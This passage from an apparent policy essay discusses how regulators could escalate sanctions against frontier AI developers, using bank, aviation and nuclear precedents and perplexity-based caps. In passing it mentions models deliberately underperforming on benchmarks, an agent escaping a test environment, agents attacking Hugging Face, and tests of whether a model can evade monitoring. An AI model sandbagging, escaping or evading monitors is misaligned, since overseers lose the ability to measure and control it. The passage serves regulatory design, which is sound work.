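In October 2024 TD, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The OCC also capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, their level on September 30. The OCC's order improved on the Wells Fargo order by letting the regulator make the banks shrink by up to 7 percent for each year they missed their deadlines. TD's business outside the United States could keep growing.

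The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped Boeing's output instead of its size. After a panel blew off a 737 Max in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the plane to 38 a month. The limit had little effect at first. Boeing delivered only 265 planes of the 737 family that year, about 22 a month, because of quality problems and then a strike. The cap began to constrain Boeing in 2025, when production returned to 38 a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 that October, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, and Boeing planned to ask for further increases of about five planes a month.

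Boeing's production cap is probably the better model for how to lift a cap, because the company could raise output a little each time it showed that it could build planes properly. It also shows why a regulator should set a cap at the firm's current level of activity, since a much higher limit gives the firm no reason to hurry to fix its problems.

All three caps used one number that the authority could check and let the firm keep serving customers. Continued service helps make the threat of a cap believable. A regulator that hesitates to close a large bank or an aircraft maker can still stop it from growing, because few outsiders lose anything they already have.

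### Which number could an AI regulator cap?

Total assets were a suitable thing to cap at Wells Fargo because the Federal Reserve's complaint was that the bank had outgrown its controls. An AI developer outgrows its controls when it trains stronger models, or runs more AI agents, than it can monitor, and no single number measures both as well as total assets measured the bank's growth.

| Measure | How well it tracks danger | How a developer could get around it |
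|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train one model | Loosely, because better methods get more out of the same computing | Train more efficiently, or split the work among several models |
| Total computing capacity | Fairly well for the number of agents and experiments, less well for what each can do | Use a partner's data centers |
| Benchmark index | Well for the skills the tests cover | Make the model underperform, or test it without its best tools |
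| Prediction loss | Well for the first stage of training, but not for later stages | Change the training so that the score gets worse and the model doesn't |
| Revenue | Poorly, since an unreleased model earns nothing | Put off sales, or give the model away |
| Users | Poorly, for the same reason | Serve customers through resellers |

Most AI laws already use training computation as their measure, but it is getting weaker. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They include models that were the most capable in the world. A cap of 10^26 operations per model would therefore have done little to constrain Anthropic.

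Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years it can do nine times as much under the same cap. To hold the developer's effective computing power constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and it would be guessing at the right figure.

A cap on total capacity has the same weakness, but it limits more of what makes a developer dangerous, because a developer needs computing power to run its agents and test its ideas as well as to train its models. Chips and electricity are also hard to hide from an inspector. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting only the computing that companies use to improve AI capabilities. They argue that a workable definition must still slow progress when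 companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss some that matters. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but that would also limit its safety research.

There is a good case for applying the simple rule to a developer under sanction, with exceptions that the regulator approves in advance. Wells Fargo could choose which assets to give up, and a developer with the same freedom might cut safety work. Suppose it uses 60 percent of its computing for customers, 30 percent to build new models and 10 percent for safety work. If customer demand rises by a tenth, the developer needs another 6 percent of its total capacity to meet it, and safety work may look like the easiest place to find it. The regulator should exempt the safety share and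 the computing needed for repairs from the cap.

Benchmark indexes come closer to measuring capability itself. The best known, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many tests into one scale. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. And a developer that would lose money if its models scored too high has a strong incentive to make them underperform on the tests.

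Revenue and user numbers are poor measures of danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that had no customers. A ban on new customers could still work as a sanction, because the developer would lose growth to its rivals and the regulator could check compliance from billing records. The ban would suit a developer that files its reports late, but it wouldn't help contain one that can't control its own agents.

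### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another measure: AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

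This would be a precaution for the whole industry, not a sanction. But Altman and Brockman also backed perplexity as a measure, which a regulator could use in a sanction.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, using only what it learned in pretraining.

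Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 before seeing it, and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric average of those probabilities is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss.

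Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI's own scores, although they would help its competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability of the right token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50 percent.

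A developer can track a model's loss during training, so it could stop a run before the model crossed the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good and harder to game than a requirement that companies write a convincing safety case, though weaker than other proposals for slowing AI.

### Kaplan's objections

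Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses in return and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with this one. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the details.

Most importantly, the loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

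OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress that followed. Such a limit would have more effect now, because OpenAI's pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3.

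Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily raise its model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the playful example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of one in 500 million. That adds about 0.1 to its loss, so a model at 0.76 would look like one at 0.86. An inspector would catch this trick, but probably not every subtler version.

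A limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

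Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better targets than the loss, but they are harder to measure, and a company could hide its model's abilities on some of them.

A regulator sanctioning one developer would avoid part of the difficulty, because it wouldn't need to compare losses across companies. Those comparisons are hard because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test texts. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its loss on internal source code, and an outsider can't run a rival's model on that code. The regulator could instead compare a developer's new model with its last one, on text the developer has never seen, much as the Federal Reserve compared Wells Fargo only with itself. The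 best cap would probably be a limit on total computing, with the regulator also tracking the loss and a set of outside tests. If either improved sharply under the cap, the regulator would know that efficiency gains were making the cap less effective and could tighten it.

If the industry agrees on shared limits, a sanction would also be simple to design. When the other companies moved up to the next limit, the offender would have to stay at the old one until it fixed its problem.

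### Falling behind

A capped developer would fall behind its competitors much faster than a bank would. Wells Fargo's customers could keep using the same current account for seven years, but few customers would want a seven-year-old model. The developer would therefore be under strong pressure to fix its problems, as the cap intends. But if it thought it could never catch up, it might fight the order instead.

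A developer seems able to survive a short pause. OpenAI says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost." It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Idle computing could cost the developer even more. A cap could leave Anthropic, which has $900.9 billion in commitments, paying for data centers it was not allowed to use. It could rent them out, since computing is scarce, but the most likely tenants would be its rivals. The regulator could soften the cap by limiting how fast the developer's computing grows instead of freezing it. If the developer and its rivals started with equal capacity, and the rivals doubled theirs in a year while the developer added 10 percent a quarter, it would end the year with 73 percent of their capacity, compared with 50 percent under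 a freeze.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection. A cap on the strongest American developer would immediately shrink the country's lead, although a cap on one of the others would leave the rest free to maintain it. Officials worried about China might then lift the cap before the developer had fixed anything, and the developer would know this. The objection is stronger against revocation, which would deprive the country of the developer's existing models as well as its future ones. It is weaker when the developer's fault is poor security, because a foreign rival that can steal the model gains from every improvement the developer makes.

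American authorities could not impose such a cap on an AI developer today without going to court. The Federal Reserve acted under a banking statute, and Wells Fargo consented to the order and gave up its right to challenge it. An AI authority would need a similar law, or a developer willing to accept a cap in a settlement. The law or settlement should let the authority lower the cap each time the developer misses a deadline, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can do with TD Bank.

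## Does escalation work when one violation may be catastrophic?

In the invented example of the developer that skipped a safety test, the regulator needed a year and two ignored orders to become 90 percent sure that the developer was an evader. Taking a year is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly. But if the first skipped test could lead to a disaster, the disaster may happen before the first deadline, and no later sanction can undo it. The developer probably couldn't pay for the damage either.

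In *Designing Smart Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair generally favor escalation but consider it inappropriate where there is a serious risk of catastrophic or irreversible damage. In their example, "the nuclear plant may have exploded" before the regulator knows how far it has to escalate. For such risks, they would impose several measures at once.

A regulator also learns very little about the risk of rare disasters from a clean record. Suppose a developer has either a 1 percent or a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the developer is the more dangerous kind has fallen only from 50 to about 48 percent. A regulator that is lenient toward firms with good records would be lenient toward both kinds.

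### Braithwaite's answer

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, thinks a regulator should begin with dialogue unless it has compelling reasons not to, even when an operator flouts its duty to run a nuclear plant safely and puts thousands of lives at risk. People see coercion as more legitimate when the regulator has tried talking first, and are then more likely to obey.

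Braithwaite also thinks that when both persuasion and penalties fail, the most common reason may be that managers lack the competence to comply. If a nuclear company's whole management is incompetent, the company must lose its license. But incompetent managers are also likely to cause accidents, so a nuclear regulator shouldn't have to go through persuasion and fines to find out that managers are incompetent.

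In their chapter on the pyramid, Ayres and Braithwaite come closest to a rule for grave risks when discussing firms that a regulator deals with only once. They think the state can punish such firms automatically only for the most serious offenses. They also want regulators to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since the offenses can be very serious and the rules go out of date quickly.

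### When to skip the milder step

A regulator can compare the expected loss from trying a milder step first with the loss from taking a stronger one. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in any week, *C* the loss it would cause, *w* the number of weeks the milder step would take to work, and *S* the loss from the stronger step. The regulator should go straight to the stronger step if *p* × *C* × *w* is greater than *S*.

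Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer can no longer reliably monitor the AI agents it uses internally. The regulator could order a repair and let the agents keep running during the eight weeks it would take. Or it could suspend the agents until the repair was done, at a cost of $50 million a week, or $400 million in total. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

| Weekly chance of catastrophe | Expected cost of eight more weeks | Better choice |
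|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 billion | Suspend |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 million | Suspend |
| 1 in 20,000 | $400 million | Either |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 million | Order the repair |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $8 million | Order the repair |

The regulator won't know which row applies. Suppose its experts think there is a 90 percent probability that the weekly chance is 1 in a million and a 10 percent probability that it is 1 in 1,000. The regulator should use the probability-weighted average, about 1 in 10,000, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the less likely case. That average favors suspension, even though the more likely figure favors the repair order.

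Now suppose inspectors could find out within a week which figure is right. The regulator then has four options:

| Option | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Order the repair and leave the agents running | $807 million |
| Suspend the agents for all eight weeks | $400 million |
| Leave them running during the inspection, then suspend them if the danger is real | $142 million |
| Suspend them during the inspection, then let them restart if it isn't | $91 million |

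The best choice is to suspend first and relax the sanction quickly, the reverse of the usual order. This is a good argument for temporary emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, provided the authority uses the time to investigate.

The rule is easy to abuse because a large enough *C* can justify stopping almost anything. If the regulator put the cost of a catastrophe at $1 quadrillion, it would suspend the agents at a weekly chance of 1 in 20 million, which nobody can distinguish from 1 in 20 billion. The regulator should therefore have evidence of a specific fault, such as broken monitoring, before it does the calculation. It should also include everyone's losses in *S*. For instance, when the government forced Fable offline, people who defended computer systems lost a useful tool.

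Ayres and Braithwaite remark in a note that wrongly imposing severe regulatory penalties would at most destroy individual firms. This supports choosing the stronger sanction in a close case, since the worst result of waiting is much worse than the loss of individual firms.

### Sanctioning precursors

The main reply to the catastrophe objection is that a regulator can escalate sanctions in response to precursors, which are incidents or breaches that did little harm but suggest a higher risk of serious harm. Skipped tests, weak security and false reports could all qualify. A developer may have several precursors before any catastrophe, so the regulator can learn from them.

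A regulator learns far more about a developer from two skipped tests than from ten years without a catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous developer skips 40 percent of its required tests and a careful one skips 5 percent. If the regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, one skipped test raises the probability that it is dangerous to 89 percent, and a second raises it to 98 percent.

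This works only if the precursor predicts the harm. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents, although injuries from slips and falls reveal little about the risk of explosions. Gunningham (2015) makes a similar point in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, arguing that regulators' risk scores for firms are unreliable if the regulator can measure only routine breaches and not rare events with severe consequences, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Late paperwork might be just as poor a guide to whether an AI developer will lose control of a model.

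The regulator also has to hear about precursors, and a developer has little reason to report one if the report brings a heavy fine. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to a confidential program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. An AI regulator could likewise respond mildly to a loss of control that a developer reports promptly, and severely to one that it hides. Braithwaite also suggests getting information from whistleblowers by letting them bring cases themselves and keep 25 percent of the penalty.

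Someone has to check what firms report. *Sexual Assault, Corporate Crime and Restorative Practices* draws this lesson from a review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found that certainty of detection helped prevent corporate crime but harsher punishment did not.

Anthropic's reports on how much AI speeds up its own research show why outside checks matter. In August 2026 the company publicly said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but omitted how close it was to two.

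After reading the private version, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access, but a regulator would need the power to inspect without permission and to publish its findings without the company deciding what to redact.

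### How nuclear inspectors use precursors

Nuclear power is a good test of this approach because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect a plant every day and close it if necessary. Since 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process, in which plants report figures such as their number of unplanned shutdowns, inspectors add their own findings, and the NRC assigns each result a color.

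For a fault that affects the reactor itself, the color usually depends on how much it raises the yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats. A green finding adds less than 1 in a million, a white one up to 1 in 100,000, and a yellow one up to 1 in 10,000. Anything higher is red. The colors then place the plant in one of five columns:

| Column | What typically puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
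|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results | Inspects how the plant found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | Several white results in one area of safety, or one yellow | Sends a team to look for wider causes |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow, or problems that persist | Examines the whole plant and may order changes |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not let the plant operate |

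A plant doesn't have to pass through every column. In 2011 the NRC issued a red finding to the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama because a valve in an emergency cooling system had failed. Nobody was hurt, but one of the plant's reactors went straight to the fourth column and stayed under heavier inspection for more than two years. The NRC chose the starting column based on the danger, and used the operator's later behavior to decide when to ease inspections.

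Most NRC findings carry no fine. The agency reserves fines mainly for deliberate violations, actual harm and conduct that obstructs its oversight, such as false reports. The usual sanction is more inspection, which the plant pays for. This seems better suited to dangerous technology than a fine, because inspection also helps the regulator find the next problem.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose ratings had all been green, found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water.

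Rust and boric acid had been clogging the plant's air filters for years, and NRC inspectors had seen signs of leakage without understanding what they meant. The indicator for leaks stayed green because the measured leak rate was within the legal limit.

The NRC also came close to acting in time. In August 2001, after operators of other plants had found cracks in similar parts, it asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a scheduled shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until February 16. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

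The NRC later estimated that the plant had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before it closed. If that risk was spread evenly, the chance during the extra 47 days was about 1 in 1,300. If an accident would have cost $100 billion and closing the plant $1 million a day, the expected cost of waiting was $77 million and the cost of closing was $47 million, so the NRC should have closed it. But the NRC didn't know about the cavity at the time, and with a much lower estimate of the risk, the same calculation would have favored waiting.

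The NRC didn't know partly because it had been misled. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary acknowledged that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about their past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. The year before, the NRC had proposed a $5.45 million fine, the largest in its history. Both sums were far smaller than the roughly $600 million that the two-year shutdown cost the company.

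### Do the ratings predict trouble?

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, so evaluators cannot test the ratings against the accidents they are meant to prevent and have had to use weaker evidence.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in 2006. By then the NRC had made more than 4,000 findings, 97 percent of them green, and had at some point put more than three quarters of the country's 103 reactors under extra oversight. The auditors thought the system had improved oversight but was not good enough at catching early signs of decline. The NRC responded by paying more attention to safety culture, meaning whether staff raise problems and managers fix them. In 2013 the auditors reported that the number of minor findings varied between the NRC's regions and that the NRC had not worked out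 why.

Safety culture may be a useful early sign. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared staff surveys at American nuclear plants with the plants' safety records. Plants with better survey results tended to have better records at the time, but the evidence for a link with later performance was weaker.

The NRC had plenty of precursors at Davis-Besse and the power to close the plant, but it misread the precursors and hesitated to order a shutdown. Its failure therefore does not show that sanctioning precursors is useless. An AI regulator would start with a harder task. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken valve adds to the chance of core damage because they know how a reactor fails and have decades of data on its parts. Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a skipped AI test, so an AI regulator's color ratings would depend much more on judgment.

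### Can regulators act fast enough?

Even a well-chosen precursor helps only if the regulator acts on it in time. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo lasted more than seven years. Gunningham and Sinclair recount that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, once pressed a lagging operator for five years before turning to the NRC. California sued OpenAI much sooner, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

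Frontier AI can advance considerably in four months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work at the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the four months before California's lawsuit were equivalent to about eight months at the earlier pace.

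The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so a regulator shouldn't plan on having more time later.

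Gunningham and Sinclair recommend a buffer zone, with the trigger for tougher action set well before the point of serious harm. Faster AI progress shrinks this buffer. If the pace of progress doubles, a capability threshold that once gave a year's warning gives six months, which is too late for a regulator that needs eight months to act. The regulator can set the threshold earlier or prepare its response in advance. Australia prepared in advance when it phased out a group of ozone-depleting chemicals. It let industry run its own scheme, but the law already contained a quota system that would start automatically if the scheme missed its targets. An automatic response also leaves a company less time to lobby against it.

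### Where to start for different violations

A regulator can safely escalate gradually when little harm can occur before a milder sanction works, or when it can reverse the harm. Otherwise, it should start with a severe sanction and ease it as it learns more.

| Problem | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Late report of a harmless incident | Warning or small fine | Delay costs little, and a harsh response would discourage reporting |
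| Honest disagreement over how well the developer ran a test | Discussion, then an order to repeat the test | Competent experts may differ |
| Skipped test on a model no more capable than those already in use | Fine and a short deadline | The added danger is probably small |
| Skipped test on a much more capable model | No release or wider internal use until the developer runs the test | The test may be the only warning |
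| Weights of a dangerous model open to theft | Immediate limits on where the developer keeps and runs it | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Agents beyond the developer's control | Immediate suspension of those agents | The harm could spread within hours |
| Deliberate false report about a dangerous capability, or refusal to admit inspectors | Suspension of the affected work, plus penalties for those responsible | The regulator can no longer judge the risk |

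Some of these immediate steps are precautions, so they apply even to a developer that discovers weak security and reports it at once. If the developer ignores the limits, it should face sanctions near the top of the scale.

A regulator with only a handful of frontier developers could also learn which of them ignore advice and start with heavier sanctions for those, as Baldwin and Black recommend. But it should be less willing to presume good faith in developers' reports than in most other matters. A false report deserves a severe response even if the model proves harmless, because false statements helped keep the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor running with a hole in its lid.

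## What would a complete set of escalating sanctions look like in use?

In the 2000s Britain tried to give dozens of regulators the intermediate sanctions they lacked. *Regulatory Justice* (Macrory 2006), a review for the government, covered 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together sent at least 400,000 warning letters and brought at least 25,000 prosecutions each year. Many relied heavily on prosecution when a firm would not take advice, even where a milder sanction would have been more suitable.

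Macrory proposed six principles for sanctions. A sanction should aim to change the offender's behavior, remove any financial gain, and deter future violations. It should also suit the offender, be proportionate to the offense and the harm, and repair the harm where appropriate. Macrory also wanted regulators to publish an enforcement policy, explain their choice of sanctions every year, check afterward whether firms had complied, and avoid perverse incentives.

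The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 turned much of this into law. It let ministers give regulators four kinds of civil sanction: fixed fines, requirements tailored to the case (including variable fines), stop notices, and undertakings that a firm offers and the regulator accepts. Two of its details would suit AI regulation. A firm under a stop notice can ask at any time for a certificate that it has done what the notice required, and the regulator has 14 days to decide. Fines go to the Treasury, so a regulator can't fund itself by punishing more firms.

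The Act's record is mixed. Regulators could use its powers only after a minister had granted them, and in 2012 the government said that any new powers to fine would apply only to firms with more than 250 employees. The Environment Agency, which got its powers in 2010, has mostly used them to accept undertakings, in which a polluter often repairs the damage and gives money to an environmental charity. Macrory had wanted no upper limit on variable fines, but the agency's were capped at £250,000 until December 2023, a very small sum for a large water company.

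The principles have lasted better than the powers. For example, the Home Office's *Regulatory Triage Assessment* cites them in proposing fines for failing to bring arriving passengers to immigration control, a problem that awareness campaigns had not solved.

### RAND's comparison of American rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, compared American security rules for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, health records and other sensitive assets. Regulators typically gave a firm that broke the rules a chance to fix the problem, often under a plan with deadlines, and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or willful violations.

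Many of the failures that Mitch and colleagues describe happened before agencies imposed any sanction. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. The number of staff investigating health privacy cases fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The chemical security program could not enforce anything after its legal authority expired in 2023. An AI regulator with an excellent set of sanctions could fail in any of these ways.

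Mitch and colleagues also sketch a regulator for AI security. A developer that failed an audit would have 30 days to fix a critical fault or 90 days to fix a moderate one, with monthly progress meetings. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines, public disclosure and a halt to training or deployment. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of yearly revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would reach that cap after 198 days, so the regulator would need to order a halt well before then.

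The study is about security, such as protecting model weights from theft. There was too little public data to show which rules worked best, so the study is more useful as a list of things that go wrong than as proof that any design works.

### An illustrative set of steps

The table below is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and it assumes a licensing law that the United States doesn't have.

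| Sanction | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | What the developer must prove to move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning and repair order | Minor breach, honestly reported | 30 days | Lead inspector | An inspector has confirmed the repair |
| 2. Published finding and fine | Missed repair deadline, or a misreported breach | 30 days | Enforcement director | It has corrected its report, and an outside audit finds no similar errors |
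| 3. Tighter license conditions, with reports certified by the chief executive | Missed deadline after a fine, or a deliberate false statement | 60 days | Panel of three people who took no part in the investigation | Its next two models go through testing without a breach |
| 4. Ban on new customers and a cap on computing | Breach of a license condition or an order | 60 days | The same panel | Outside testers confirm every repair |
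| 5. Suspension of training and internal use | Missed deadline under the cap, or inspectors shut out | 90 days | Five-member board | Inspectors have full access, and new managers run the work |
| 6. Revocation | Suspension has failed | 180 days for customers to leave | The board, with a court's approval | It can only apply again, under new management |

The regulator can start at a higher step when waiting would be too dangerous, but it must explain in writing why a milder sanction would not be enough. It can also order a developer to stop a dangerous activity immediately, at any step. A stop order lapses after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with fresh reasons. The developer can appeal to a tribunal against tighter conditions or any more severe sanction, and the tribunal has 21 days to rule. After a developer moves back down, the violation stays on its record for three years, and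 the developer starts one step higher if it commits another.

### A developer that misreports a test

Suppose a licensed developer has promised in its safety framework that, before its engineers start using a new model, it will test whether the model can evade monitoring. On March 1, 2028, it gives a new model to 400 engineers before finishing the test. On March 15 it tells the regulator that the test was complete. An employee contacts the regulator on April 10. Two days later inspectors compare the developer's report with the access logs, and the regulator orders the developer to stop using the model until it finishes the test.

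Using the model is worth $10 million a week to the developer, so the developer has gained $60 million in six weeks. If the regulator catches one such breach in four, the fine has to be at least $240 million to remove the incentive. The regulator therefore sets it at $320 million, which is still $240 million after a 25% discount for full cooperation within 30 days.

In the first version, the developer repairs the fault promptly. On April 14 it hands over all its test records and emails, which show that a team leader marked the test complete because it was due to finish that night, but it then crashed. The regulator can be fairly confident that the developer was careless rather than dishonest, because a developer with something to hide would have been slower to open its files. The test ends on April 26 and the model passes, so the regulator lifts the stop order on April 28. It publishes its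 finding on May 15 with a fine of $240 million. An outside audit finds no similar errors, and the case closes on July 30. Cooperating saved the developer $80 million and let its engineers use the model again within weeks.

In the second version, the developer resists:

| Date | What happens | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| April 12 | The developer says it has stopped using the model, but withholds its test records | Not much, since cautious lawyers might advise the same |
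| May 15 | The regulator publishes its finding, imposes the $320 million fine and demands the test and the records within 30 days | Publicity and money aren't enough: June 14 passes with neither |
| June 20 | The panel tightens the license conditions, and inspectors move in on July 1 | On July 18 they find engineers using a renamed copy of the model, in use since June 3. Carelessness can't explain that |
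| August 1 | The panel bans new customers, caps computing and moves to bar the chief executive, who had certified on July 5 that nobody was using the model | The developer will give up growth to avoid the test |
| October 5 | The board suspends training and internal use, because the developer shut inspectors out on October 2. Customers keep an older, tested model | The company's directors won't replace the managers responsible |
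| January 3, 2029 | The suspension deadline passes, and the board considers revocation | Whether customers have found other suppliers, and whether anyone at the company is willing to comply |

The test takes two weeks, so finishing it would cost the developer only $20 million. The developer might still refuse because it expects the model to fail, which could keep the model out of use for a year and cost $520 million.

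The fine does little to change this calculation, because the developer owes most of it whether or not it now runs the test. If it holds out past June 14, it loses only the $80 million discount. But suppose the ban on new customers costs the developer $200 million in August and $400 million in September, as missed customers accumulate. By the end of September, refusing has cost more than failing the test would have. A developer that cared only about money and believed the regulator would go this far would have run the test in April. If it still refuses in October, it probably expects the board to back down or fears that the result would have consequences far worse than a year's delay, and the second possibility is a strong reason to suspend its work.

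In this version, the regulator made a serious mistake by relying only on the developer's word that engineers had stopped using the model, so the renamed copy ran for 45 days before anyone noticed. The regulator should have sent inspectors in with the stop order in April, even though the table puts inspections two steps higher.

### Signs that the system is failing

If a regulator has to publish its decisions, others will be able to see when it skips steps without giving reasons. The decisions will show different sanctions for two developers that committed the same breach, with no explanation for the difference.

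Endless negotiation is harder for outsiders to spot, because each extension looks reasonable. RAND's sketch lets officials adjust deadlines at the monthly meetings, which becomes worrying if they do it four times for the same sanction. The law could limit each sanction to one extension and require approval from someone outside the team that deals with the developer every day.

A regulator depends on the developer if it can't rerun a test without the developer's engineers, or if it reads the logs with the developer's model. Government agencies can become dependent too. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. If agencies come to rely on a developer in this way, they will ask the regulator to be lenient with it. The regulator needs its own testers and tools from at least two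 suppliers, and agencies need a backup for any model they can't do without.

The last failure is a sanction that a developer has no way to get lifted. The sign is a list of sanctioned developers that only gets longer, or a developer that has made every required repair and can't find out what else it must do. Britain's 14-day certificate is a good remedy.

### Secret control over releases

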